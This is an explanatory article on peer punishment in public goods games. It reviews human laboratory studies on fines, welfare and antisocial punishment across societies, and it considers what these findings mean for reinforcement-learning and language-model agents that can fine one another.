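# Risks of training artificial agents to punish one another

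## Why punishment is used, in people and in artificial agents

Peer punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce another group member's. Economists, biologists and psychologists study it as an answer to free riding, in which people who share a benefit can each do better by leaving the rest to provide it. A passenger who dodges the fare still rides the bus, and a tax evader still drives on the roads. States deal with such people through inspectors and courts. In groups that have neither, members often enforce the rules on one another. During the 1984 British miners' strike, for example, mining communities shut strike breakers out of football teams, bands and choirs (Fehr and Gächter, 2000, *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*).

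Researchers have since given artificial agents the power to punish one another, because agents that share a resource or a task have the same incentive to free-ride as people do. Among people, fines can cost a group more than they gain it, sometimes fall on cooperators, and may provoke retaliation. Whether artificial agents are likely to have the same problems depends on why anyone punishes, and most of what researchers know about that comes from one laboratory game.

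### The public goods game

In a public goods game each of *n* players receives *y* tokens and decides, without seeing the others' choices, how many to keep and how many to pay into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all the players, whatever each of them paid in. If player *i* pays in *g<sub>i</sub>* tokens, that player's payoff is

payoff of *i* = *y* − *g<sub>i</sub>* + *a* × (*g*<sub>1</sub> + *g*<sub>2</sub> + … + *g<sub>n</sub>*)

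Here *a* is the marginal return, the amount each player gets back from each token anyone puts into the pot. The game poses a dilemma when *a* is less than 1 but *n* × *a* is more than 1, because each token then returns less than one token to its contributor but more than one to the group.

Fehr and Gächter gave each of four players 20 tokens and set the marginal return at 0.4. If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player gets 0.4 × 80 = 32, for a group total of 128. If one player instead keeps all 20 tokens, the pot holds 60 and each player gets 24 from it. The three contributors end with 24 each, while the fourth has 44, including the 20 kept back. That player is a free rider, someone who shares in the common benefit but contributes little or nothing. The group's total falls to 116.

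A player gains the same amount by keeping their tokens whatever the others do. Gintis, Bowles and colleagues (2003) calculate in *Explaining altruistic behavior in humans* that contributing all 20 tokens leaves a player 12 worse off and the other three 24 better off in total. A player who cares only about tokens therefore contributes nothing. If all four reason this way, each keeps the original 20, and the group has 80 tokens instead of the 128 it would have if everyone contributed everything.

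In a survey of 12 such experiments that Fehr and Gächter draw on, real players began by paying in between 40 and 60 percent of their tokens on average. By the last round, 73 percent of the 1,042 participants paid in nothing.

### Adding a fine

Peer punishment happens in a second stage, where the players see what each of the others paid in. Each player may then spend tokens, called the fee, to reduce the payoff of anyone in the group by an amount called the fine. The experimenter keeps both, so nobody gets richer by punishing.

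In the most common version, each token a punisher spends takes three from the target. If each of the three contributors spends 2 tokens to punish the free rider, who has 44, the free rider loses 18 and is left with 26, which is less than the 32 that contributing would have earned. Each punisher drops from 24 tokens to 22.

Fines deter free riding only if the free rider expects them, and by the usual economic reasoning no free rider should. Contributions are already made when the second stage begins, so a player who cares only about tokens, and who will never meet the others again, gains nothing by spending 2 tokens on a fine. Everyone can foresee this, so players should contribute as little as if the second stage did not exist. Repeating the game a known number of times does not change this. Nobody would punish in the last round, so nobody has a selfish reason to punish in the round before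 it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### What Fehr and Gächter found

Fehr and Gächter tested this prediction on 112 students at the University of Zurich in early 1996. The students played anonymously at computers, ten rounds with fines available and ten without. Some stayed in the same group of four throughout. The experimenters reshuffled the others every round, so a punisher was unlikely to benefit if a free rider later reformed.

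In this first experiment, each punishment point a player assigned took away 10 percent of what the target had earned in the first stage, instead of following the one-to-three rule. The punisher paid a fee of 1 token for one point, 2 for two, 4 for three, and so on up to 30 for ten. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* (Hetzer and Sornette, 2013) treats the result as roughly equal to a fine of three tokens per token of fee.

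The experimenters also prevented players from building reputations. They listed the other players' contributions in a random order each round, so no one could track a particular person across rounds. Players learned how much they had lost to fines but not who had fined them.

Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, came out as follows.

| Groups | Fines available? | All ten rounds | Final round |
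|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled every round | No | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Reshuffled every round | Yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | No | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Fixed | Yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the fixed groups, 82.5 percent of players contributed all 20 tokens in the final round with fines. More than half of these same people contributed nothing in the final round without them. Some sessions began with fines and others ended with them, so the order of play does not explain the difference. Contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced fines and dropped as soon as they removed them. This immediate change suggests that much of the effect came from the threat of fines, before anyone had imposed one.

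Players mostly fined free riders, and they imposed larger fines on those who paid in less. In the fixed groups, someone who paid in at least 14 tokens less than the others' average was fined 6.8 points on average, about two thirds of that round's earnings. When a fixed group fined a player who had held something back, that player paid in more the next round in 89 percent of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average. In the reshuffled groups, the share was 78 percent.

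Fehr and Gächter published a second experiment in 2002, with the simpler one-to-three fine. *Punish or perish?* (Sigmund, 2007) describes six rounds without fines followed by six with them, in groups arranged so that no two players met twice, a stricter rule than in the first experiment. Contributions fell in the first half and rose in the second. More than 80 percent of the players punished at least once, although a reformed free rider's later contributions could benefit only other people. Fehr and Gächter called this altruistic punishment, a term still in use.

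Ten fixed groups of Swiss students are weak support for a general claim, but many similar experiments have followed. *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) pooled 83 studies with 7,361 participants in 18 societies, all built on the Fehr and Gächter design. Punishment raised contributions overall. The effect ranged from large in Denmark and China to slight in Turkey and South Africa, and it was greater in societies where people say they trust one another. The two papers made peer punishment the standard remedy for free riding in the laboratory.

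### Who pays for the punishing

When punishing costs tokens, players can gain by leaving it to others, which is called second-order free riding. In the earlier example, three contributors each spend 2 tokens to fine the free rider. If one of them leaves the fining to the other two, that player ends the round with 24 tokens instead of 22. The fines then fall from 18 tokens to 12, and the free rider keeps 32, exactly what they would have earned by contributing, so the fines no longer deter free riding.

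Sigmund considers how the problem develops over generations in a population where successful behaviour spreads. If almost everyone contributes and punishes, a few free riders cannot get established, because nearly everyone fines them. But a newcomer who contributes and never punishes does as well as the punishers when there is no one to fine, and slightly better whenever a free rider appears. Such newcomers slowly multiply until there are too few punishers to stop free riders from taking over. Punishers also cannot easily get started, because a handful of them among many free riders would pay fees constantly and change little.

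An obvious fix is to fine people who fail to punish. But people can also fail to fine the non-punishers, which would require another level of fines, and so on. Sigmund notes that experiments had found no evidence that people punish at these higher levels.

Yet people do punish, even those one would expect to leave it to others. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, compared people inclined to match what others contribute with people inclined to contribute nothing unless threatened. Both groups fined, to a similar degree, those who had contributed less than the punisher had. A taste for cooperation therefore cannot explain why people punish.

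Anger is a more likely motive for punishment than the hope of future cooperation. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* (2023) reviews evidence that people who pay to punish often report anger, and that participants punish more when experimenters make them angry beforehand. In one public goods experiment it cites, by Dickinson and Masclet, players who had a chance to vent their feelings went on to punish less. If players were paying to secure future cooperation, venting should have made no difference.

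Outside the laboratory, fear can keep angry people from punishing. Players in Zurich had much less to fear because they were hidden behind computers. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) describes an experiment in which actors dropped either an empty coffee cup or a large bag of rubbish in front of waiting passengers at two railway stations in Cologne. Passengers who answered a survey said the bag bothered them more, but about one in seven bystanders rebuked the litterer in either case. Among respondents who were bothered but would have kept quiet, 60 percent gave fear of retaliation as the reason.

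### Agents that learn from reward

The first kind of artificial agent discussed here is the reinforcement learner, a program that improves by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as how much everyone contributed in the last round, then picks an action and gets a numerical reward. Its policy is the learned rule for choosing an action from what it observes, and at first this is close to random. Over many thousands of rounds, the training algorithm makes actions that led to more reward than usual slightly more likely and the others slightly less likely.

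In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once, each from its own reward. Each agent's environment includes the other agents, whose policies are also changing, so an action that earned a high reward early in training may earn a low one later. When four such learners play the public goods game, each rewarded in its own tokens, training pushes contributions down, largely because each token an agent contributes returns only 0.4 tokens to it.

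Punishment is one more action an agent can choose, and it subtracts the fee from the agent's own reward and the fine from the target's. The fine makes the target's last action less attractive to it, which helps if that action was keeping its tokens. The punisher loses the fee immediately and can gain only later, through changes in other agents' behaviour. That gain can be large. A free rider who reforms and contributes 20 tokens gives every member of the group 8 tokens a round, so the punisher recovers a fee of 2 within one round if the group stays together. But the punisher has to discover this connection by trial and error while the other agents are also learning and changing their behaviour, and the other contributors receive their 8 tokens whether or not they helped with the fee. The students in Zurich punished even in groups that dissolved after each round, but an agent rewarded only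 in its own tokens should learn to stop punishing in such groups, because it gets no later gain.

### Agents that write their decisions

A language-model agent uses a large language model to make its decisions. Developers train the model to predict text from a very large body of human writing, then train it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. To have the model play a game, a researcher gives it the rules and the play so far in a prompt and asks for a decision. The model produces a few lines of text, a program extracts the number that represents the decision, and the researcher includes the outcome in the next prompt.

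In most such set-ups the model does not change during the game. It can respond to a fine only through the record in the prompt, and any tendency to punish comes from its earlier training and the wording of the researcher's request. This makes its behaviour harder to interpret than that of a reinforcement learner. Human writing is full of fairness, grudges and revenge, and it includes many accounts of the public goods game itself. A model that fines free riders much as the students in Zurich did may be working out what the fine will achieve, or it may be reproducing a familiar pattern from that writing. Wording matters for the same reason. Fehr and Gächter described their game to the students in neutral terms, and a prompt that uses "punishing" instead of "deducting points" gives the model a different text to continue, even though the payoffs are identical.

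### Which failures need a human being

If agents of these two kinds can fine each other, which of the human failures are they likely to repeat, and which depend on human anger or pride?

Some problems with punishment follow from the payoffs and don't depend on emotion. Fees and fines destroy tokens whether people or artificial agents pay them, and any player can save the fee by leaving punishment to others. This second-order free riding might be even worse among reinforcement learners, since they lack the anger that leads people to punish when it does not profit them. It is less clear whether retaliation depends on emotion. In people it looks like wounded pride, but a player who reliably retaliates may also teach the others to leave it alone, and a reinforcement learner could discover this by trial and error without any pride. A language model might also retaliate because the people in its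 training text so often do.

Experiments can separate these possibilities only if their rules allow the failure in question to occur. The students in Zurich never learned who had fined them, so a player who wanted revenge could only guess at a target, and the data could not have shown a feud between two particular players. Every experiment with artificial agents needs the same check of whether an agent could see who had fined it, whether it could retaliate, and whether the game went on long enough for retaliation to matter.

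## When punishment raises cooperation and lowers welfare

Fees and fines destroy tokens, so higher contributions do not necessarily make a group better off. Economists therefore look at welfare, the group's total payoff after fees and fines. Whether punishment raises welfare depends on how many extra tokens people contribute for each token they spend on punishing.

### The break-even point

In a group of four with a marginal return of 0.4, each contributed token returns 1.6 tokens to the group, a gain of 0.6. When a player pays a fee of 1 token to impose a fine of 3, the group loses 4. That punishment has to bring in 4 ÷ 0.6, or about 6.7, extra tokens before the group is back where it started. For any public goods game with *n* players and a marginal return of *a*,

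extra tokens needed = (fee + fine) ÷ (*n* × *a* − 1)

The less each contributed token adds to the group's total, the more contributions must rise to offset the loss from a punishment. In a group of 20 with a marginal return of 0.06, each contributed token adds a net 0.2, so offsetting the same punishment takes 20 extra contributed tokens. In a group of four with a marginal return of 0.7, it takes just over 2.

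The length of the game matters because the extra tokens can arrive over several rounds. In the earlier example, a free rider kept 20 tokens while three others contributed everything and then spent 2 tokens each on fines. The fees of 6 and fines of 18 cost the group 24 tokens. If the free rider contributes all 20 tokens from then on, the group gains 12 a round and recovers its loss in two rounds. Most free riders increase their contributions by less. One who contributes 5 more tokens a round, close to the average response in the fixed groups in Zurich, adds only 3 tokens a round to the total, so the group needs eight rounds to recover.

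The threat of a fine costs the group nothing if nobody has to impose it. If all four players contribute 5 more tokens because the others could fine them, the group gains 12 tokens a round, enough to pay for three one-token punishments every round. But the threat works only if players believe that free riding will cost them something. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2024), groups of four students played 40 rounds. Contributions climbed throughout in groups where players could pay to reduce one another's earnings. When players could only send disapproval points that didn't affect anyone's earnings, contributions rose at first and then fell, until they were no higher than in groups with neither option.

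### Two answers in 2008

Two experiments published in 2008 seemed to produce conflicting results on whether punishment is beneficial. In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) recruited 104 people from Boston-area colleges to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in effect a two-player public goods game. A player could cooperate, which cost 1 unit and gave the partner 2, or defect, which gained 1 unit and cost the partner 1. In some sessions, players could also punish, paying 1 unit to take 4 from the partner. Each round had a three-in-four chance of leading to another, so pairs played about four rounds on average before the computer rematched them.

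The option to punish raised cooperation from 21.2 to 52.4 percent of decisions, but average payoffs did not change significantly because the losses from punishment roughly offset the gains from cooperation. In this game, an act of cooperation adds 1 unit to the pair's total, a defection adds nothing, and a punishment destroys 5. The extra cooperation added an average of 0.31 units per decision, while punishment, though used in only 7.6 percent of decisions, destroyed an average of 0.38. In a second version, where cooperating gave the partner 3 units, cooperation rose from 43.0 to 59.7 percent, and the gain and the loss again nearly cancelled out.

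The people who punished most also earned least. In the first version, the five highest earners never punished, and winners generally responded to defection by defecting themselves. Dreber and colleagues concluded that punishing is maladaptive in games of cooperation. Their payoff results don't support a claim this strong, because people who never punished may still have gained from partners who cooperated for fear of punishment. The punishers' low earnings therefore don't show that everyone would do better without them.

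In *When Punishment Pays*, Roberts (2013) objects that the result does not carry over from pairs to groups. In a pair, a player can answer a defection by withholding cooperation, which hurts only the defector. In a larger group, withholding contributions hurts everyone, but a fine can target the free rider. The players in Boston also could not cooperate in any round where they punished, whereas players in a public goods game punish after they have chosen their contributions.

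Dreber and colleagues acknowledged that punishment might raise payoffs in longer experiments. Later that year Gächter, Renner and Sefton reported that it did. In their experiment, 207 people played in fixed groups of three for either 10 or 50 rounds, with or without fines (Yong, 2008, *Why punishment is worth it in the end*). Punishers again paid 1 token to take 3 from another player. Each token contributed returned 0.5 tokens to each member, according to the University of Nottingham's account, *The benefits of punishment* (2008), so the group gained 0.5 tokens overall. Each punishment removed 4 tokens and therefore had to bring in 8 extra tokens of contributions for the group to break even.

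Over 10 rounds, fines raised contributions by 3.6 tokens per player per round but lowered earnings by 4.7. The extra contributions alone would have raised earnings by 1.8 tokens, so fees and fines must have taken about 6.5. Over 50 rounds, fines raised contributions by 9.6 tokens and earnings by about 3. The extra contributions were worth 4.8 tokens, so fees and fines took only about 1.8.

Besides having time to recover early losses, people who knew they would play 50 rounds contributed more and punished less in the first ten than people who knew they would play only ten. In Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, Gächter said this was because over the long run "punishment just works as a threat". The effect wore off in the fiftieth round, when earnings dropped sharply. Some players still fined free riders in that round, although there was no later round in which anyone could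 reform.

Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, found the same pattern over 30 rounds at the University of Melbourne. They used groups of four, a marginal return of 0.4 and the one-to-three fine, so the break-even figures given earlier apply exactly. The amounts below are in tokens per player per round.

| | Rounds 1–15 | Rounds 16–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution without fines | 5.89 | 4.45 |
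| Contribution with fines | 12.33 | 14.76 |
| Gain from the extra contributions (0.6 per token) | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Fees paid | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Loss from fees and fines (4 per token of fee) | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Net change in earnings | 0.0 | 5.0 |

In the first half of the experiment, groups with fines contributed twice as much as groups without them but earned no more. Slightly more than half of the later improvement in their relative earnings came from a fall in punishment. The rest came from contributions, which kept rising in groups with fines and falling in groups without them. Engelmann and Nikiforakis had only ten groups in each version, so it is uncertain when groups with fines began to earn more.

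### Varying fourteen features at once

Each of these experiments changed one or two rules and held the others fixed, so the results could not show whether length mattered more than group size, for example, or whether the effect of length depended on some other rule. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features together. Its 7,100 online participants made 147,618 decisions under 360 conditions.

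| Feature | Values tested |
|---|---|
| Punishment | available or not |
| Group size | 2 to 20 players |
| Game length | 1 to 30 rounds |
| Marginal return | 0.06 to 0.7 |
| Contribution type | any amount, or all or nothing |
| Contribution framing | tokens start with the player (opt-in) or in the pot (opt-out) |
| Communication | chat window or none |
| Visibility of outcomes | players see what others earned, or do not |
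| Anonymity | players see who punished or rewarded whom, or do not |
| Known ending | players know the number of rounds, or do not |
| Cost of one punishment or reward | 1 to 4 tokens |
| Fine per token of fee | 1 to 4 tokens |
| Reward, a payment that raises another player's earnings | available or not |
| Reward per token spent | 0.5 to 1.5 tokens |

The researchers paired games that shared every rule except whether players could punish. In the first wave, 3,618 people played 335 games. This wave covered many kinds of game but measured each one poorly, because the researchers ran each condition only once. In the second wave, 3,482 people played 417 games built on 20 new designs, which the researchers picked at random and registered publicly before collecting any data. For each design, 8 to 12 groups played with punishment and a similar number played without it.

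Comparing such different games requires a common scale, because full cooperation multiplies earnings much more in some than in others. Alsobay and colleagues used normalized efficiency:

normalized efficiency = (group's earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) ÷ (earnings if everyone contributes everything − earnings if nobody contributes)

The two benchmarks, 80 and 128 tokens for the group of four in Zurich, assume that nobody punishes or rewards anyone. With one free rider and no fines, the group earns 116 tokens, which gives a score of 0.75. If the three contributors then spend 2 tokens each on fines, the group earns 92 and the score falls to 0.25. A negative score means the players would have earned more if they had neither contributed nor punished.

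In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of players' tokens and lowered normalized efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63. In the second wave, contributions rose from 74 to 82 percent and efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.68, though the drop in efficiency was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). The evidence that punishment raised cooperation is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lowered average welfare.

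Outcomes varied widely around these averages. In the first wave, punishment raised efficiency by 43 percent in the most favourable games (from 0.56 to 0.80) and cut it by 44 percent in the least favourable (from 0.78 to 0.44). *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Science* in April 2026, gives the same range and the same numbers of conditions and participants.

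The 43 percent figure probably overstates what punishment can achieve. With only one run per condition, the researchers had to pool similar designs into 20 clusters, and the highest and lowest of 20 noisy estimates will exaggerate the true spread. In the second wave, which measured each design more precisely, the largest gain was 29 percent and the largest loss was again 44 percent. The researchers calculate that roughly a third of the variation in their estimates comes from real differences between designs and the rest comes from sampling error. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a share that large.

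### Which rules made the difference

Alsobay and colleagues next tried to predict how punishment would affect earnings in 20 new game designs. They trained statistical models on the first wave, then gave each model the rules of the new designs and the groups' earnings without punishment. The best model, a regression with interactions between every pair of features, explained 53 percent of the variation in earnings with punishment. The pooled guesses of 53 academics explained 2 percent, and those of 500 laypeople explained 5 percent. No individual forecaster did better than the model.

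To find out which rules the model relied on, the researchers scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much the prediction error rose. Scrambling communication raised it by 60 percent. The next largest increases came from contribution framing (18 percent), contribution type, game length (11.5 percent), the visibility of outcomes, and the availability of rewards (4.6 percent).

A chat window and the option to reward each made punishment more beneficial, whatever the other rules were. Other features helped or harmed depending on the rules they were combined with. Longer games improved the results of punishment only when players could chat, and the improvement was smaller when players could see one another's earnings. The opt-out framing helped when players could contribute any amount, but it did harm when they had to contribute all or nothing. Showing players one another's earnings made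 the benefit of this framing smaller and its harm greater.

The experiment cannot establish why these combinations matter. The researchers suggest that chat lets a group agree on what it expects and coordinate its fines, and that over a long game such an agreement can make fines unnecessary. Seeing others' earnings may discourage punishers, because they learn that people who leave the punishing to others end up richer.

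The size of the fine relative to the fee hardly affected the predictions, which is surprising because it enters the break-even calculation directly. A larger fine destroys more tokens but may also deter more free riding, and these effects could roughly cancel out. Alsobay and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may have learned quirks of the first wave. A higher marginal return made punishment more beneficial, as the calculation implies, but added little to the predictions. The model already had the group's earnings without punishment, which may contain much of the same information.

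The importance of communication is the most secure of these findings, because communication ranked first in all five models the researchers tried. The order of the other features differed between models, and all five were trained on only 150 pairs of games.

### What becomes of the 2008 results

The payoff result in Dreber and colleagues describes the average game well, since punishment there increases cooperation without increasing welfare. Their pairs also played briefly and without talking, and the new model predicts little benefit from punishment under those conditions. Their broader conclusion, that punishing is maladaptive in games of cooperation, does not fit the designs in which groups gained substantially from punishment. Alsobay and colleagues compared groups, not individuals, so they did not test whether the highest earners in a group avoid punishing.

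The new data add a condition to Gächter, Renner and Sefton's result, because a longer game made punishment more worthwhile only if players could communicate. Yet the students in Melbourne gained from punishment in later rounds without communicating. One likely reason is that they had more room to improve. Without fines they contributed 26 percent of their tokens, compared with 73 percent among the online players. If a group of four already contributes 73 percent, even perfect deterrence raises contributions by only 5.4 tokens per player, which gains each player 3.2 tokens at a marginal return of 0.4. Fees of just over 0.8 tokens per player would cancel that gain, and the Melbourne students spent more than this in their first 15 rounds. The online games also stopped at 30 rounds, so silent groups might still have gained by round 50.

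### Measuring whether punishment helped

A cooperation rate alone cannot show that punishment helped. Engelmann and Nikiforakis also ran groups in which players could retaliate against those who fined them. These groups contributed 12.6 tokens per player on average, close to the 13.5 in groups with ordinary fines, so the two systems look about equally good if only contributions are recorded. But even in the second half, the groups that could retaliate did not earn significantly more than groups with no fines.

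Researchers also cannot assume that a result from one setting applies in another. In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), Abdullah Almaatouq, who co-wrote the 14-feature study, warns of a large gap between these games and real policy problems. He advises policymakers to run experiments in the setting that concerns them. The gap is wider still for artificial agents, because the players in these games were people. To learn whether punishment helps such agents, researchers need to run the same agents without it and compare payoffs after subtracting fees and fines. Where a paper omits that comparison, readers can often calculate it from the contributions, the number of punishments and the payoff rules, as in the Melbourne table.

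For reinforcement learners, the measured effect of punishment on welfare also depends on which rounds are counted. An average over all of training includes fines that the agents imposed while still acting almost at random, whereas an average over only the final rounds omits earlier losses. If training takes place in a simulation, the early losses have no effect outside it, and the later rounds are the better guide. If agents go on learning after deployment, their early fines can use up real money or computing time, and the group may need many rounds of better cooperation to make up the loss.

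## Punishment of those who cooperate

The students in Zurich mostly fined people who had contributed less than the rest. Players in some other cities have fined generous contributors just as heavily, which economists call antisocial punishment. According to The Conversation's *Why we sometimes hate the good guy*, about 20 percent of all punishment falls on a group's most cooperative members. These fines destroy tokens, as all fines do, and also weaken the threat of punishment, because a player who expects a fine whether or not they contribute has little reason to do so.

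### Two definitions

Researchers disagree about who counts as a cooperator. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) classifies a fine as antisocial if the target contributed at least as much as the punisher. *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2004) uses the term "perverse punishment" for punishment of people who contributed more than the group's average. Nicklisch and Wolff (2010) note that the early studies, including Fehr and Gächter's, compared the target's contribution with the group average, while more recent ones compare it with the punisher's own contribution.

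Suppose four players contribute 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens, an average of 12.5. If the player who gave 5 fines the one who gave 10, the fine is antisocial but not perverse. If the player who gave 20 fines the one who gave 15, it is perverse but not antisocial. The definition of antisocial punishment therefore includes some fines that may be meant to make a below-average contributor give more. The choice of definition may matter little for comparisons between countries, since *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?* suggests that the pattern Herrmann and colleagues found would look similar under either one. The text below uses Herrmann and colleagues' definition unless it gives another.

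### How fines on contributors undo deterrence

A contributed token costs its owner 1 − *a* after the owner's share comes back, or 0.6 tokens when the marginal return is 0.4. A player who cares only about tokens will contribute only if doing so lowers the fine they expect by more than that. For a contribution of *g* tokens, the condition is

expected fine for contributing nothing − expected fine for contributing *g* > (1 − *a*) × *g*

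Only the difference between the fine for free riding and the fine for contributing affects a player's choice, so a heavy fine for free riding is not enough by itself. In the standard game, that difference must exceed 12 tokens for a player to gain by contributing all 20 tokens rather than none.

The table shows the choice facing a fourth player when the other three contribute everything.

| Fines the fourth player expects | Earnings from free riding | Earnings from contributing 20 | Gain from free riding |
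|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 32 | 12 |
| 18 for free riding, none for contributing | 26 | 32 | −6 |
| 18 for free riding, 6 for contributing | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| 18 for either | 26 | 14 | 12 |

If a player is fined the same amount for contributing as for free riding, the fines don't change how much more the player earns by free riding. The group loses 24 tokens in fees and fines whichever the player chooses.

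If the fine for free riding is large enough, players can still do better by contributing even when contributors are sometimes fined by mistake. In Boston, one of the cities Herrmann and colleagues studied, players spent an average of 2.74 tokens on fining anyone who had contributed at least 11 tokens less than they had. A free rider facing three such players would lose about 25 tokens, so a player would still do better by contributing even if contributors expected to lose 12 tokens to fines.

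### Sixteen cities

Herrmann and colleagues ran the same experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds of the standard game without fines and ten with the one-to-three fine. Players again did not learn who had fined them. The researchers chose students of similar age and social background so that differences between cities would be less likely to reflect differences in who took part.

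Players fined free riders about as heavily in every city, but the cities differed greatly in how heavily players fined people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, for the four cities with the least antisocial punishment and the four with the most.

| City | Without fines | With fines | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Least antisocial punishment* | | | |
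| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| *Most antisocial punishment* | | | |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

In Riyadh, Athens and Muscat, fines did not increase contributions, so the groups lost both the money they spent on punishing and the money the fines destroyed. Across all 16 cities, the rank correlation between antisocial punishment and contributions was −0.90.

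Some of that correlation probably arises because low cooperation leads to antisocial punishment. Participants in the cities where cooperators were later fined most had already contributed least in the first round with fines, before anyone had been fined. Herrmann and colleagues therefore compared groups that started from the same level of contributions. Each extra point of antisocial punishment was associated with later contributions that were 2.2 tokens lower, or 1.3 lower after adjusting for differences between cities. Each extra point of punishment for free riders was associated with later contributions about 0.5 tokens higher.

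Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013) point out in *Homo homini lupus?* that in 12 of the 16 cities, people who received antisocial punishment did not contribute less afterwards, so the damage may not come mainly from cooperators who give up after an undeserved fine. The free riders' response varied more. In cities with more antisocial punishment, each punishment point raised a low contributor's next contribution by less (a rank correlation of −0.87). The difference-in-fines condition predicts this, although Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that people in some cities may feel less ashamed when others fine them.

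Herrmann and colleagues also looked for national characteristics that might explain the differences. They measured civic norms with survey questions about whether tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging are justifiable, and they used a World Bank index for the rule of law. Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where civic norms or the rule of law was weak. Participants in countries with stronger civic norms also fined free riders more heavily, but the rule of law had no clear effect on those fines.

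Sixteen groups of students cannot show which national characteristic matters. Antisocial punishment also correlated with several other measures, including how individualist a society is. The economist Herbert Gintis linked it to how democratic a society is, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* notes that China scores poorly on democratic freedoms and still had little antisocial punishment.

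*The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies* (Weber, Beranek and colleagues, 2021) reports a later experiment in which 388 students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey played a single round with fines, which left no time for grudges to build up. The researchers predicted more antisocial punishment in Morocco and Turkey, but the amounts were similar in all four countries. The Americans and British did contribute more, mainly because they expected more from others, and were more likely to expect fines for free riding. Earlier single-round games had found antisocial punishment in Russia and almost none in Switzerland, so a country's level may depend on the experiment's design as well as culture.

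### The same people fine both

In *'Altruistic' and 'Antisocial' Punishers are One and the Same*, Eriksson, Cownden and colleagues (2014) reanalysed the 16-city data and found that "altruistic" punishers, who fine low contributors, overlap with "antisocial" punishers, who fine high contributors, although the terms suggest two kinds of people. Within groups, the players who most often fined low contributors also tended to fine high contributors more often. The correlation averaged a modest 0.29 but was positive in every city. How often players fined low contributors was unrelated to how much they had contributed when there were no fines.

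In a second experiment, with 160 people in Sweden, Eriksson and colleagues had another group member decide how much of each player's money to contribute, so a high contribution helped the group at that player's expense. Among the people who had fined low contributors but never high ones in the ordinary game, 60 percent fined the person deciding for them for giving too much, and only 37 percent for giving too little. Many people who had seemed to punish in defence of cooperation were therefore willing to punish cooperation when it came at their own expense.

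Suleiman and Samid (2021), in *Punishment Strategies across Societies*, sorted the players in the 16 cities by whom they fined. In Boston, 45 percent fined only people who contributed less than they did, 10 percent fined both free riders and cooperators, and 4 percent fined only cooperators. In Athens, 10 percent fined only those who contributed less, while 55 percent fined both free riders and cooperators. Suleiman and Samid call players who fined both "norm-keepers" because they think these players dislike any departure from their own standard. The data don't establish this motive, because a player who fined free riders for free riding and cooperators out of revenge would fall into the same group.

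### Why fine a cooperator?

Herrmann and colleagues thought revenge was the most likely motive in most cities. A free rider who is fined can guess that a high contributor was responsible and fine a high contributor in the next round. In their pooled data, players imposed more antisocial punishment after receiving more punishment. But Suleiman and Samid point out that this link was statistically significant in only two of the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment, Samara and Seoul. It was also significant in Boston and Zurich, where antisocial punishment was rare.

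They then tested whether revenge explained the fining of cooperators, in an experiment with 192 students in Haifa. Some students stayed in fixed groups for six rounds, and others never met the same person twice. Players spent about as much on fining cooperators in both conditions, although revenge should be more common in fixed groups, where the suspected punisher is still present. Players also did not fine cooperators more after being fined themselves. The comparison between fixed and reshuffled groups is weak because the reshuffled players provided only five independent sessions.

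Stronger evidence comes from the first round with fines, when nobody had yet received one. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, reanalysed that round in all 16 cities. In Muscat, Minsk, Samara, Riyadh and Dnipropetrovsk, they found no significant difference between how often players fined free riders and how often they fined cooperators. Revenge for earlier fines may add to antisocial punishment, but it cannot be how it began in these groups. (Revenge within the same round requires a further stage, which these experiments did not have.)

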